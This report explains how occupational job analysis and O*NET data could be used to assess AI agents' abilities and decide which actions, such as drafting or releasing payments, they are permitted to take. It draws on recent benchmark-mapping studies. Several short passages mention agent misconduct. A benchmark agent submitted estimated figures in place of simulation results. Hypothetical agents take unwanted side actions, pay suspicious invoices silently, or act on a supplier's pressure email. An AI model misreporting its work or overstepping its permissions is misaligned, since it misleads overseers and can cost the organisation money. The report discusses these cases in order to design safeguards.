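# Using occupational job analysis to classify AI agents' capabilities and set their permissions

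## What job analysis is and how it could apply to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as files, a browser or a payment system, to complete a task. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which actions to allow it. In an accounts department, the agent might read suppliers' records, draft payments for a person to approve, or release the money itself. AI models usually come with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but an overall score averages over many kinds of work. An agent that scores 85% could have failed mostly on puzzles unrelated to accounts work, or mostly on matching invoices to orders. A finance manager who sees only the overall score cannot tell which, so the score is little help in deciding which of the three actions to allow.

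Employers have long had a similar problem with people, and industrial-organisational psychologists, who study behaviour at work, developed job analysis to deal with it. Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine (2001), in a chapter of the *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology*, define job analysis as gathering, analysing and structuring information about a job's components, surroundings and requirements. Analysts watch people work, interview them and their supervisors, read manuals and records, and often send out a questionnaire. They usually produce a job description, which covers duties, equipment and working conditions, and a job specification, which covers the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) that the work requires.

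The specification takes more inference than the description, and psychologists have disagreed about whether it belongs to job analysis. Harvey argued in 1991 that the term should not cover deriving human attributes. Sanchez and Levine disagree, arguing that translating activities into attributes is what makes job analysis psychological and that people without a psychological background often fail at it. Applying job analysis to an AI agent also requires this translation, because a list of duties alone doesn't show what to test.

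Employers use the results of job analysis to write hiring tests, plan training, appraise performance and set pay. Certification and licensing bodies use them to decide what an examination must cover. In the United States, federal guidelines from 1978 ask employers to tie their selection procedures to important job behaviours, and to identify those behaviours through job analysis. Sanchez and Levine describe a case from Dallas, where the city made firefighter candidates climb a six-foot fence within a set time. More women than men failed, and a court asked the city how the climb related to the job. The city answered with job analysis data showing that the average fence in its area was six feet high and that competent firefighters often had to scale fences. An organisation that lets one AI agent release payments but bars another would want to be able to justify the difference with similar evidence.

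### Describing the work and describing the worker

The older tradition describes the work itself. Time-and-motion studies in the early twentieth century broke factory jobs into single movements, and in 1922 the psychologist Morris Viteles used job analysis to select employees for a trolley car company. The best-known later form is the task inventory, a list of everything that people in a job do. Christal and his associates at a US Air Force laboratory pioneered it to collect task information on hundreds of occupations. A well-made task statement has a verb, an object, a source of instruction and a result. Workers or supervisors rate each task on measures such as importance, frequency, time spent and difficulty of learning. An inventory may need anywhere from a few dozen statements for a simple job to several hundred for a complex one.

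The wording of a task matters. Sanchez and Levine give the example of a police officer who "handles citizen complaints", which leaves unclear whether the officer only writes the complaint down or tries to resolve it, and with how much autonomy. "Handles supplier payments" is vague in the same way, because it doesn't specify whether an agent drafts payments or releases them, which is the distinction the manager cares about.

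Task statements are specific to one job, so they do not allow comparison between jobs. Worker-oriented methods make comparison possible by applying one fixed list of human attributes or general behaviours to every job. The most relevant example here is Edwin Fleishman's work on ability requirements. Fleishman and his colleagues complained that psychologists had no common set of dimensions for describing tasks, and so could not relate performance on one task to performance on a similar one. They gave people many different tasks and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which performances rise and fall together, to infer a smaller number of underlying abilities. They then built rating scales on which judges estimate how much of each ability a task requires, with diagrams of yes-or-no questions to help, such as "does the task require fine muscular adjustments?"

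The scales had some early empirical support, all of it from human performers. Theologus and Fleishman (1971), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, reported a validation study for the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Sanchez and Levine cite further work by the same pair in which judges' ability ratings correlated with how well people performed the tasks.

A job analyst could describe a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices in either way. A task inventory might include "compares each invoice with the purchase order, following the department's approval rules, to decide whether to pay it" and "enters approved payments in the banking system, from the signed list, so that suppliers receive them on the due date". A worker-oriented description might list written comprehension, number facility, deductive reasoning (applying a general rule to a particular case)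 and perceptual speed (comparing figures quickly and accurately). A manager can use the inventory to see where money might be lost or misdirected. The list of abilities makes it possible to compare the clerk with an insurance assessor or a pharmacist and to choose existing tests, but it doesn't show that the job involves a banking system.

The choice of job analysis method matters more for some uses than for others. In a 1980 study by Levine, Ash and Bennett, which Sanchez and Levine discuss, personnel specialists wrote very similar selection exams from job descriptions produced by different methods. Sanchez and Levine suggest that detailed analysis may still be worth the expense when the inference is more complex than grouping jobs or choosing a test, such as deciding what a training programme should contain. Setting an agent's permissions seems closer to the complex case, because permissions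 apply to particular actions and a coarse description can group very different actions together.

### How O*NET is organised

The Occupational Information Network (O*NET), the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, holds both kinds of description. It replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose last edition, in 1991, described more than 12,000 titles based on visits by trained analysts. According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), critics objected that the dictionary's task descriptions gave no common language for comparing jobs. An advisory panel that first met in 1990 recommended a replacement, contractors finished a prototype a few years later, and data collection in its current form began in 2000.

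O*NET describes occupations, which are broader than jobs. The National Research Council's *Human Resource Management* (2010) uses firefighters as an example. An occupational analysis covers all firefighters, while a job analysis covers those who work for the city of Detroit. Because of this difference, most employers in the Council's review used O*NET as a starting point and then collected data on their own jobs. An organisation with an AI agent would have to do the same, since no national database can record which payment system the agent will be able to access.

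Release 31.0 of the O*NET database (August 2026) has data from job-holders and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). The most specific layer of the database is the task statement. The *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance. All other tasks are "supplemental".

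O*NET groups tasks under broader work activities, which many occupations share. Release 30.3, from May 2026, has 41 general activities (such as getting information), 332 intermediate ones and 2,087 detailed ones. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to one general activity. The release's *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 links between task statements and detailed work activities (DWAs). Tasks from different occupations can link to the same detailed activity, which makes task information partly comparable across occupations when it otherwise would not be.

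O*NET describes workers by their knowledge, skills and abilities, among other things. Knowledge means organised principles and facts in a field, such as biology or administration, and O*NET had 33 such fields in May 2026. Its skills are now divided into 10 *Essential Skills*, such as reading and mathematics, and 25 *Transferable Skills*, such as problem solving. Abilities are meant to be more basic and more lasting. O*NET's *Abilities* page defines them as "enduring attributes of the individual that influence performance". It has 94,640 ratings, covering 52 abilities in 910 occupations on two scales: importance, or how much the ability matters to the job, and level, or how much of it the job needs.

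The 52 abilities come from Fleishman's taxonomy. O*NET sorts them into 21 cognitive, 10 psychomotor, 9 physical and 12 sensory abilities. An agent that works only on files and web pages doesn't need trunk strength or arm-hand steadiness, so any analysis of software agents will rely mainly on the cognitive group.

The last large category is work context, the conditions under which people do the job. It currently has 57 elements. A September 2026 technical report proposes 81, including new ones on remote work, digital collaboration and electronic performance monitoring.

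In O*NET, job-holders and occupational experts rate tasks, knowledge, work activities and work context, while occupational analysts rate abilities and maintain the detailed work activities. In December 2025 O*NET updated its ratings of work styles, which are roughly personality requirements, for 891 occupations using a method that combines AI with expert judgement. Whether the analysts' ability ratings are reliable enough to build on is a separate question.

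### Six steps from tasks to permissions

Sanchez and Levine borrow the phrase "inferential leaps" for the inferences that connect a job analysis to its use. One leads from work activities to the attributes a worker needs, another from those attributes to a test or training programme, and a third directly from the work to a measure of job performance. Using job analysis to set an AI agent's permissions takes six steps of reasoning, each of which requires an assumption.

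1. *List the tasks.* Someone writes down what the agent would do, at a level of detail that keeps drafting apart from releasing. This assumes that the work divides into separate tasks, and that lists of human work cover what an agent does. O*NET's lists have gaps on that score.
2. *Link each task to abilities.* Experts judge which abilities matching an invoice requires, and how much of each. The assumption is that the task makes the same demands on an agent as on a person. A clerk adds up figures in the head; an agent may call a calculator.
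3. *Measure the agent.* Test items give an estimate of the agent's level on each ability. Here the assumption is that the agent has a level that stays put. The National Research Council describes human abilities as fairly stable over much of a person's life, but a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and an operator can change its instructions or tools.
4. *Check validity.* The organisation needs evidence that the tests measure the abilities in question and that the scores predict performance of the task. For this it must have some independent record of good and bad work. Even with people, the ultimate measure of job performance is often unavailable, and researchers settle for something nearer to hand.
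5. *Set a pass mark.* Somebody decides what score, or what error rate, counts as competent. That presupposes an answer to how much error the organisation can bear on this task. Human job analysis has tools that come close, such as a scale on which experts estimate how many barely acceptable workers are good at a given element of the job.
6. *Set permissions.* The agent receives access to some actions and not to others. The step assumes that the technical controls can separate those actions, so that an agent with access to the payment system can save a draft without being able to send it. It also assumes that competence is the right ground for access.

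Mistakes in one step of such a chain carry into later steps. If each of the six steps were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would be right only about 53% of the time. Researchers have studied each step in people, AI models or both, but there seems to be no study that follows the whole chain from a task list to the consequences of the permissions an agent received. Good evidence on one step therefore supports only that step. Human job analysis has a milder version of the same gap because, according to Sanchez and Levine, its consequences are rarely evaluated.

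Using the chain also means taking the task as fixed and judging whether the agent is good enough for it. This follows the American tradition of looking for the worker who best fits the job. Rohmert's AET, a German method, is used to assess whether a job's design puts too much strain on the worker, and to adapt the job if it does. Agents do not suffer ergonomic stress in Rohmert's sense, but changing the job is a useful option for them too. For example, a manager who doubts an agent's arithmetic can cap the size of its payments or have ordinary software do the calculations.

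### Ability, permission and trust

Ability, permission and trust are easy to confuse in discussions of what an agent "can" do. An agent is able to do a task if it performs the task well enough under stated conditions. It has permission if someone has given it the technical or legal means to take the action. An organisation trusts it to work unsupervised if nobody checks each action before it takes effect.

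An agent's ability, its permissions and the degree of trust placed in it can vary independently. An agent may be able to release payments but have no credentials for the bank. Another may have permission to release them because a manager gave it a clerk's login, although nobody has tested whether it can do so correctly. If a person countersigns every payment, the agent has permission to act but works under supervision. If the firm later checks only one payment in twenty, the agent's ability and access stay the same, but the firm is trusting it more.

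Ability tests are most directly relevant to the first of the three. The "other characteristics" in KSAOs relate more closely to trust. Sanchez and Levine mention police officers who act impulsively and destroy evidence at a crime scene. These officers may have all the reasoning ability and legal knowledge the job requires. Similarly, a high score on number facility doesn't show whether an agent will follow its instructions when a supplier emails to urge immediate payment.

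Trust also depends on facts about the task that have nothing to do with the worker, and task-oriented job analysis can help assess them. Research on task inventories found that analysts can identify the most important tasks by adding ratings for consequences of error and difficulty of learning. Difficulty for human learners may be a poor guide to which tasks are hard for an AI model. Ratings for consequences of error should apply to AI much better, because those consequences depend mainly on the action and on who can catch a mistake. Releasing a payment probably takes no more skill with numbers than drafting one, but a colleague may notice a mistake in a queued draft before any money leaves the account.

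## Listing the tasks an agent performs

Listing an agent's tasks starts with choosing a unit, and O*NET offers three: the occupation, the task statement and the work activity. Researchers have described AI systems with all three, but each leaves out information that matters for setting permissions.

### Occupations, task statements and work activities

The occupation is the most familiar unit, and governments publish employment and wage figures for it, but it fits agents badly. An agent seldom does everything a person in the occupation does, and it may do parts of several. The agent in the accounts department might match invoices, email a supplier about a late delivery and repair a broken spreadsheet formula. Calling it an accounts clerk would suggest that it does the rest of a clerk's job and leave out its work for purchasing and IT.

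Task statements are narrower than generic activities such as "track goods or materials". Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) used them in *Future of Work with AI Agents* to survey which tasks workers want agents to take over. They argued that tasks within one profession vary widely and depend on context, and that generic activities don't reflect people's actual responsibilities. They kept only tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month, which left 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations. For example, credit analysts study financial statements to determine how risky a loan would be. Shao and colleagues point out that this task involves data analysis, risk evaluation and a decision. Even a task statement can therefore be too coarse for setting permissions, since a bank might let an agent do the analysis but not make the decision.

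Classifying results by work activity makes them comparable across jobs. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) labelled 615 questions from business school cases with O*NET activities at all three levels of detail (24 general, 55 intermediate and 108 detailed). With labels like these, a manager can look for evidence about an activity even if nobody has written a test for the occupation. But the same activity can carry very different risks. "Getting information" covers both reading a supplier's public price list and opening a file of employees' bank details.

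Task statements are probably the best starting point for setting permissions because they are the closest to actions. Work activities are more useful for finding existing tests.

### Mapping agent benchmarks onto O*NET

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) uses O*NET to find out which kinds of work AI developers test agents on. It covers 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. To qualify, a benchmark had to put the agent in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and include some tasks that correspond to real work.

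Wang and colleagues built two taxonomies. One sorts work by domain, starting from O*NET's 23 job families (such as legal work) and branching into occupations and their tasks. The other sorts work by O*NET's 41 general work activities, which they call skills and group under four headings: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. They avoided O*NET's own list of skills because entries like "active learning" were too abstract to match to an agent's actions.

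OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model, read each task's instructions and the text of the taxonomy, then picked every category that applied. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost no new categories. GPT-5 therefore labelled 10,288 tasks, about 14% of the total. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of them and a valid skill for 95.5%.

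People then checked some of the labels. In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe two annotators and a sample of 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. Their appendix instead describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% on domains and 93% on skills. Most disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because of the work involved.

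Agreement of about 90% seems good enough for a broad survey, but the students were judging labels GPT-5 had already chosen, which probably produces more agreement than asking them to label the tasks from scratch. An error rate near 10% would also matter more to an organisation that used such labels to set a particular agent's permissions.

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of the skills (35 of 41 activities). Skill coverage is higher because a single task often involves several general activities but belongs to a narrow occupational setting.

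The tasks are also very unevenly spread. By far the largest share falls in O*NET's computer and mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples belong to management and 0.3% to legal work. The dominant skills are getting information and working with computers, which represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when workers are weighted by how important the activity is in their occupation.

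Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do. Wang and colleagues think developers favour work that is easy to specify and check. An accounts agent that negotiates with suppliers would be doing work benchmarks rarely test.

### Why coverage does not show competence

A benchmark covers a category of work if at least one of its tasks falls into that category, whether or not any agent can do the task. For example, Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts, divides computer-based professional work into 55 subdomains. One of its test sets has 55 tasks, chosen to cover every subdomain. The best agent in the mid-2026 results fully completed 23.6% of those tasks, though newer models may well do better.

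Performance also varied widely between fields. Two leading models averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Because each subdomain has so few tasks, even a pass is weak evidence of how a model would perform on other work in that subdomain.

Those averages include partial credit, which can make an agent look more useful than it is. In one benchmark task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate injecting plastic into a mould and report pressures, times and weights. It set up the simulation correctly, but some of the numbers it submitted were estimates rather than results from the software. It still scored 0.476 out of 1, though those numbers might have been worse for a factory than none.

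Patel and colleagues found a similar gap on their business cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% with partial credit but gave a complete answer to only 49.6% of the questions. Requiring a complete answer is harsh for open-ended questions, where a good answer may miss a point on the marking list. But the complete-answer rate matters more than the partial-credit score when no one will fill in what is missing before the answer is acted on.

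Competence depends on the length of a task as well as its category. Wang and colleagues split records of agents' work into steps and used the number of steps as a measure of complexity. They then defined an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate still reaches a chosen threshold. If SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the threshold, such as 80%, then:

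autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Even in software engineering, which has the most tests, agents succeeded much less often as tasks became more complex. A manager could use a curve of success against complexity to give an agent short tasks and keep the long ones for people.

A weakness of this definition is that it takes the maximum, so an agent that reaches the threshold at six steps but misses it at two still has an autonomy level of six. This may be a problem in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others particularly on simpler tasks.

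### Two other ways to build a list

Wang and colleagues used O*NET's categories mostly unchanged, while Sun and colleagues reworked them for agents. Sun and colleagues used a language model to screen all 1,016 entries in O*NET's occupation file for work that people can do at a computer and that produces something others can check. After merging variants of the same occupation, they had 117 occupation codes. They grouped these into 51 subdomains by field, method and type of product, and allowed an occupation to appear in more than one.

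Some digital work already common in research and professional practice had no suitable entry, so Sun and colleagues drew on technical roadmaps and plans from US research agencies to add four subdomains and extend seven others. The new subdomains brought the total to 55.

The result suits software agents better than a raw list of occupations, but it has its own bias, because Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose outcome can be checked. They would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because software can compare the copy with the original. Plenty of work that an organisation might delegate, such as calming an angry supplier, has no reference answer, so they would exclude it.

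Coverage figures depend on the list, too. GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments, covers 47.8% of the domains in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy but 16 of the 55 subdomains (29%) on Sun and colleagues' list. A developer who advertises broad coverage of human work should therefore specify which list the figure is based on.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) starts from agents instead of occupations. Many people who use agents write skill files, which contain a short description of a job for the agent and instructions for doing it. Lee and colleagues took a collection of about 3.8 million such files from GitHub. After they removed duplicates and files that were unavailable, incomplete, too briefly described, not in English or unrelated to work, 887,568 remained.

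The researchers compared the description in each skill file with 17,951 O*NET task statements. A language model converted every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured the similarity between each description and each task by how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction. They averaged each task's similarity over all the skill files, then averaged the results over the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041.

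The advantage of this method is that people wrote the files for agents, so the data reflect work that somebody wanted an agent to do. But the scores are averaged across all the files, so a task could have one perfectly matching skill file and still score low because the other 887,566 or so describe different work. The files also don't show whether an agent ever completed the task. Lee and colleagues caution that their data probably overrepresent technically sophisticated early adopters, and that an agent may divide a task into different steps than a person would.

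The study used only the short descriptions. The instructions in the same files might be more informative for setting permissions, since they can name the tools and accounts the agent needs.

### Criticism from job analysts

Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed research of this kind for the centre that runs O*NET, where Lewis works. They examined 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. Eleven of the 19 focused on tasks, four mainly on knowledge, skills or abilities, and four on job advertisements. The review covers AI's effect on human jobs, and a model of job performance for agents was outside its scope, but most of its criticisms also apply to agents' task lists.

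Putka and colleagues complain that these studies make little use of what psychologists know about analysing jobs. Most of the studies treat doing a job as performing its tasks, but psychologists also recognise contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues, cooperating and making an effort beyond one's formal role. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance much less, though they have not measured this, and they suspect that earlier studies overstated how much of a job AI can automate.

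O*NET does not list cooperative and supporting behaviours for each occupation, so a task list copied from it will omit them. A clerk who sees an odd invoice may mention it to a colleague, even if no task statement requires this. An agent that has only the clerk's task list might pay the invoice without telling anyone.

Another criticism is that a job may be more than the "sum of its parts". Adding up scores for separate tasks can miss the order in which people do them and how they depend on each other. This seems even more important for permissions. It may be acceptable for an agent to edit suppliers' bank details if a person releases the payments, or to release payments if a person controls the bank details. But an agent with both permissions could send money to the wrong account without anyone else being involved.

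Putka and colleagues also doubt that human experts can judge what AI will do to a job. A clerk may not know what current AI can do, and an AI researcher may not understand the clerk's work. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of individual quirks but can't supply knowledge that all the raters lack.

Shao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having about 1,500 workers rate how much they wanted AI to do each of 844 tasks, and 52 AI experts rate whether current systems could do it. Workers didn't have to guess what AI could do, but the experts still had to judge tasks from jobs that most of them had probably never done. The experts' agreement on capability was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.539, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

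Putka and colleagues prefer to have several language models make the ratings, because a model can draw on information about both the job and AI. They would run each model several times to see how consistent the ratings are. Using several models would expose disagreement between them, but not a mistake that they all share, such as a tendency to overrate AI. They recommend checking the ratings against earlier research and, in some cases, independent experts, which would help catch shared mistakes.

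They propose 16 indices for O*NET, none of which yet exists:

- Four concern what a job requires. Two would rate whether AI can show the knowledge and skills that an occupation needs, and two would mark which software skills and advertised skills relate to AI.
- Four concern tasks. They would rate whether AI can automate the work or help people do it, for single tasks and for whole occupations.
- Four ask the same questions about contextual behaviour. Language models would first have to generate lists of this behaviour, since O*NET has none.
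- Four concern overall performance, two using occupation descriptions and two using job advertisements.

Researchers could use the indices to compare the average rating of an occupation's tasks with a rating of the occupation as a whole. A large difference would support the view that task lists miss something. But even a complete set of indices would only estimate what AI can do, and a manager also needs to know what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

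### What O*NET leaves out for agents

O*NET describes work done by people, and it omits some facts that an agent's permissions depend on, often because employers deal with them elsewhere or a human worker would take them for granted.

An agent may do work that isn't part of any human job, such as checking a mailbox every minute through the night or reviewing another agent's output. No task statement will describe that work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed O*NET list cannot represent new work that agents create. The subdomains that Sun and colleagues added, by contrast, cover work that people already do.

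A task statement describes an action and perhaps its purpose, but not its side effects. While comparing an invoice with a purchase order, an agent might copy both into a shared folder or trigger an automatic message to the supplier. Benchmarks can miss these effects too. In Agents' Last Exam, scores depend mainly on what the agent delivers, so a correct spreadsheet could earn full marks even if the agent did something unwanted while making it.

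Employers set access rights, so task statements don't mention them and benchmark designers have to choose them. Sun and colleagues run each agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), where it can read the input files but save its work only in an output folder. A good score under those restrictions is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with access to a live accounting system.

O*NET rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, but not by whether they can be undone. A draft payment is easy to delete, but recovering a sent payment may require help from a bank or the recipient. O*NET's work context ratings don't solve this because they describe a whole occupation, not the individual actions within it.

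O*NET's task list seems to change slowly compared with agents, which can gain a new tool in an afternoon. The release that Lee and colleagues used had 18,797 task statements, only 41 fewer than the newer file, though this difference doesn't count statements that O*NET replaced. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper used the release from November 2024, which adds to the delay. Job advertisements change faster, but Putka and colleagues warn that they follow no common standard and serve partly as marketing.

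### What to add before setting permissions

An organisation can still start with the relevant task statements from O*NET and split them wherever the agent could stop before a step with serious consequences. It then needs to find out what the agent actually does. Job analysts watch people work, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is reading the logs of its actions.

The method Wang and colleagues used to measure complexity could help list an agent's tasks. It groups clicks and other small actions into steps with a purpose, and groups those into larger steps. In their example, a series of clicks becomes "adjust title fonts and sizes", which is part of editing a document's layout and theme. Lee and colleagues suggest using records of agents' operations to keep task lists current. These records cover only what an agent has already done, so someone must also list what else its access would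 let it do.

Each entry on the list then needs details that O*NET doesn't hold. The table gives an example for two tasks in the accounts department.

| What to record | Drafting a payment | Releasing a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Read invoices and supplier records; save drafts | Send instructions to the bank |
| Side effects | A draft appears in the approver's queue | Money leaves the account; the supplier may receive a notice |
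| How to undo it | Delete the draft | Ask the bank or supplier to return the money, which may not work |
| Who could catch a mistake | The person who approves the payment | Possibly nobody until the next check of the accounts |
| Risky combinations | Permission to approve its own drafts | Permission to edit suppliers' bank details |
| When to stop and ask | The purchase order is missing | The amount is unusual or the bank details have changed |

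The last row adds back some of the cooperative behaviour that a list of tasks leaves out. The row on combinations covers separate tasks that can become more dangerous together. These additions are based on reasoning about the actions involved, and none of the studies above tests whether they lead to better permissions.

The list should also record the date and the agent's model, instructions and tools, so that people can tell when it no longer applies. Someone who knows the accounts should write the list with someone who knows the agent. In a small firm, these might be the clerk and whoever installed the software.

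## Linking each task to the abilities it requires

Job analysts avoid testing people on every task in a job by working out which abilities each task requires. One test of number facility, for example, can then serve as evidence about several tasks. An organisation could do the same with an AI agent, because testing it on every task takes a lot of work when there are dozens of them, and the testing has to start again whenever the list of tasks changes.

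### How experts build the links

Procedures vary, but a typical one has five steps.

1. *Rate the tasks.* Subject-matter experts, usually experienced workers and their supervisors, rate how important each task is and how often it comes up. The analyst drops the trivial ones.
2. *Rate the abilities.* The experts rate how much each ability matters to the job, and often whether a new worker needs it from the first day. A hiring test has no reason to cover something the employer will teach.
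3. *Fill in a matrix.* Tasks go down the side and abilities across the top. Each expert rates how much each task depends on each ability.
4. *Drop the weak links.* The analyst averages the ratings and removes links below a cutoff. An ability with no strong link to an important task doesn't belong in the test. A task with no strong links at all suggests that the list of abilities is incomplete.
5. *Choose the test.* The remaining links justify testing some abilities and leaving out others.

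The table below shows average ratings from five imaginary experts for three tasks in the accounts department. For each task, the experts rated each ability 0 (not needed), 1 (helpful) or 2 (essential). Problem sensitivity is O*NET's name for noticing that something is wrong or likely to go wrong.

| Task (importance out of 5) | Written comprehension | Number facility | Perceptual speed | Problem sensitivity |
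|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order (4) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Draft a payment (3) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Release a payment (5) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A cutoff of 1.5 leaves three links: perceptual speed for matching and for drafting, and problem sensitivity for releasing. Written comprehension narrowly missed the cutoff on two tasks. With so few raters, one person's opinion can decide what goes into a test. If one expert had rated written comprehension 2 instead of 1 for either of those tasks, its average there would have been 1.6 and the test would have had to include it.

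To get a single test for the whole job, an analyst can multiply each link in the matrix by the importance of its task and add up each column. This gives perceptual speed a score of 16.0, problem sensitivity 15.2, written comprehension 15.0 and number facility 10.8. These totals are a poor basis for permissions because they don't show how much the tasks differ. Problem sensitivity, for example, is essential for releasing a payment but hardly matters for drafting one. An organisation that grants permissions task by task should therefore read the matrix one row at a time.

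In the United States, employers have a legal reason to keep this kind of record. Under federal guidelines from 1978, if a hiring test screens out one group of applicants much more often than another, the employer has to show that the test measures something the job requires. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish, a test's content should also be closely linked to the demands of the job.

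The guidelines are stricter about abstract traits. An employer can defend a typing test by showing that the job consists largely of typing, but can't defend a test of intelligence or judgement mainly by showing that it resembles the work. The employer needs other evidence, such as a study showing that people with higher scores do the job better. These rules protect people, so they don't apply to software, but the reasoning still seems relevant to agents. Most of the abilities an organisation would test in an agent are abstract, and a matrix of expert opinions would be weak support for testing them.

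Such studies need a reasonable number of workers, which many jobs don't have. The National Research Council describes a workaround called job component validation, in which employers take a component that many jobs share and use evidence about which tests suit it. An organisation with one new agent has a similar problem, but the existing evidence about components comes from people.

### Importance and level

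O*NET rates the importance of each ability from 1 to 5. Its level scale runs up to 7 and has examples of work, called anchors, beside some points. An organisation can use importance to choose which abilities to test and level to decide how difficult the test should be.

Importance and level ratings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose experts rate number facility 5 for importance and 2 for level in entering payments, because the sums are easy but have to be right. For forecasting next year's cash flow, they rate it 3 for importance and 5 for level, because the calculations are harder but the forecast also depends on many other things. An agent that tests at level 4 has enough number facility for payments but too little for forecasting. A manager who looked only at importance might conclude that payments need a stronger agent than forecasting does, and give this agent the forecast.

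O*NET's own ratings seldom separate importance from level so clearly. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two ratings in early tests. In a 2009 analysis of later O*NET data, Michael Handel found an average correlation of 0.92. The Council's panel considered the scales largely redundant and suggested that using only one would save money and effort, but O*NET still collects both.

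Some of the overlap may be real, since jobs that rely heavily on an ability often need a lot of it. Raters may also form one general impression and use it for both ratings. Either way, an organisation that wants to find tasks where an ability is important but needed only at a low level will probably have to rate its own tasks.

### How O*NET's analysts rate abilities

Eight trained analysts rate all 52 abilities for each occupation. O\*NET uses analysts rather than job-holders because analysts probably understand the definitions of the abilities better, and some job-holders may inflate their ratings to influence decisions about pay or training (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025, *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*).

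The disadvantage is that analysts don't do the job themselves. At the time of the Council's review, the analysts also didn't watch or interview the people who did, but worked from written material. A panel of eight industrial-organisational psychologists had decided which work activities and working conditions were relevant to each ability, and the analysts saw only those that job-holders had also rated important enough. O*NET's ability ratings therefore depend on links the panel had already made between abilities and work.

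The links between tasks and abilities can be wrong. Reeder and Tsacoumis (2015), in *O*NET Analyst Occupational Ratings*, revisited the links between abilities and physical work after users complained that ratings of physical and psychomotor abilities for some occupations differed from what they expected. If a link leaves out relevant information, all eight analysts will miss it and may agree closely on a bad rating.

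Agreement among the analysts is high. Burgoyne and Reeder report on 4,056 combinations of occupation and ability, covering 78 occupations. They flagged only 11 level ratings for having a margin of error of more than one scale point either way. The analysts also ranked the abilities within an occupation very consistently, with a median reliability of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

Easy cases among the 52 abilities inflate that last figure. A tax preparer, for example, clearly needs written comprehension more than peripheral vision. Analysts would probably agree less if they ranked only the cognitive abilities that matter for a software agent.

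A harder test is whether analysts agree on which occupations need more of a given ability. Here the median reliability for eight analysts was 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level, based on ten rounds of ratings. The figures vary a lot between abilities, and they depend on the number of raters. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

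The table gives Burgoyne and Reeder's importance figures for one and eight analysts. The middle column applies the formula to two.

| Ability | One analyst | Two analysts (calculated) | Eight analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Number facility | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Problem sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

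A small firm might ask two people to rate its tasks. Even if they were as consistent as O*NET's analysts, their average rating for perceptual speed would have a reliability of 0.58, well below O*NET's target of 0.80. Level ratings are more reliable, but a single analyst's level rating for selective attention (concentrating without being distracted) still has a reliability of only 0.32.

High reliability also doesn't prove that the ratings are right. The Council's panel warned that analysts might agree partly because the written material was oversimplified. Agreement may also be high because analysts who rate an occupation again can see its earlier average ratings, which probably pulls their new ratings towards them. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement has dipped slightly in rounds with more new occupations because analysts had no earlier ratings to consult.

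### Problems with the scales

The Council's panel found several problems with the scales. One is that the question about what level of an ability someone needs "to perform" the job doesn't specify whether this means barely adequate, average or excellent performance. An organisation setting permissions needs to know the minimum level, but an O*NET rating may describe a higher one.

The anchors caused more trouble. Panels of experts had suggested examples of work at different levels of each ability, and other panels had placed them on the scale. In early testing, many job-holders found that the examples came from occupations they knew nothing about. The high anchor for reading comprehension was a surgical journal article, which mixes reading ability with medical knowledge. The Council's panel pointed out that someone who knows surgery might find such an article easy, while a Nobel laureate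 in literature might not understand it at all.

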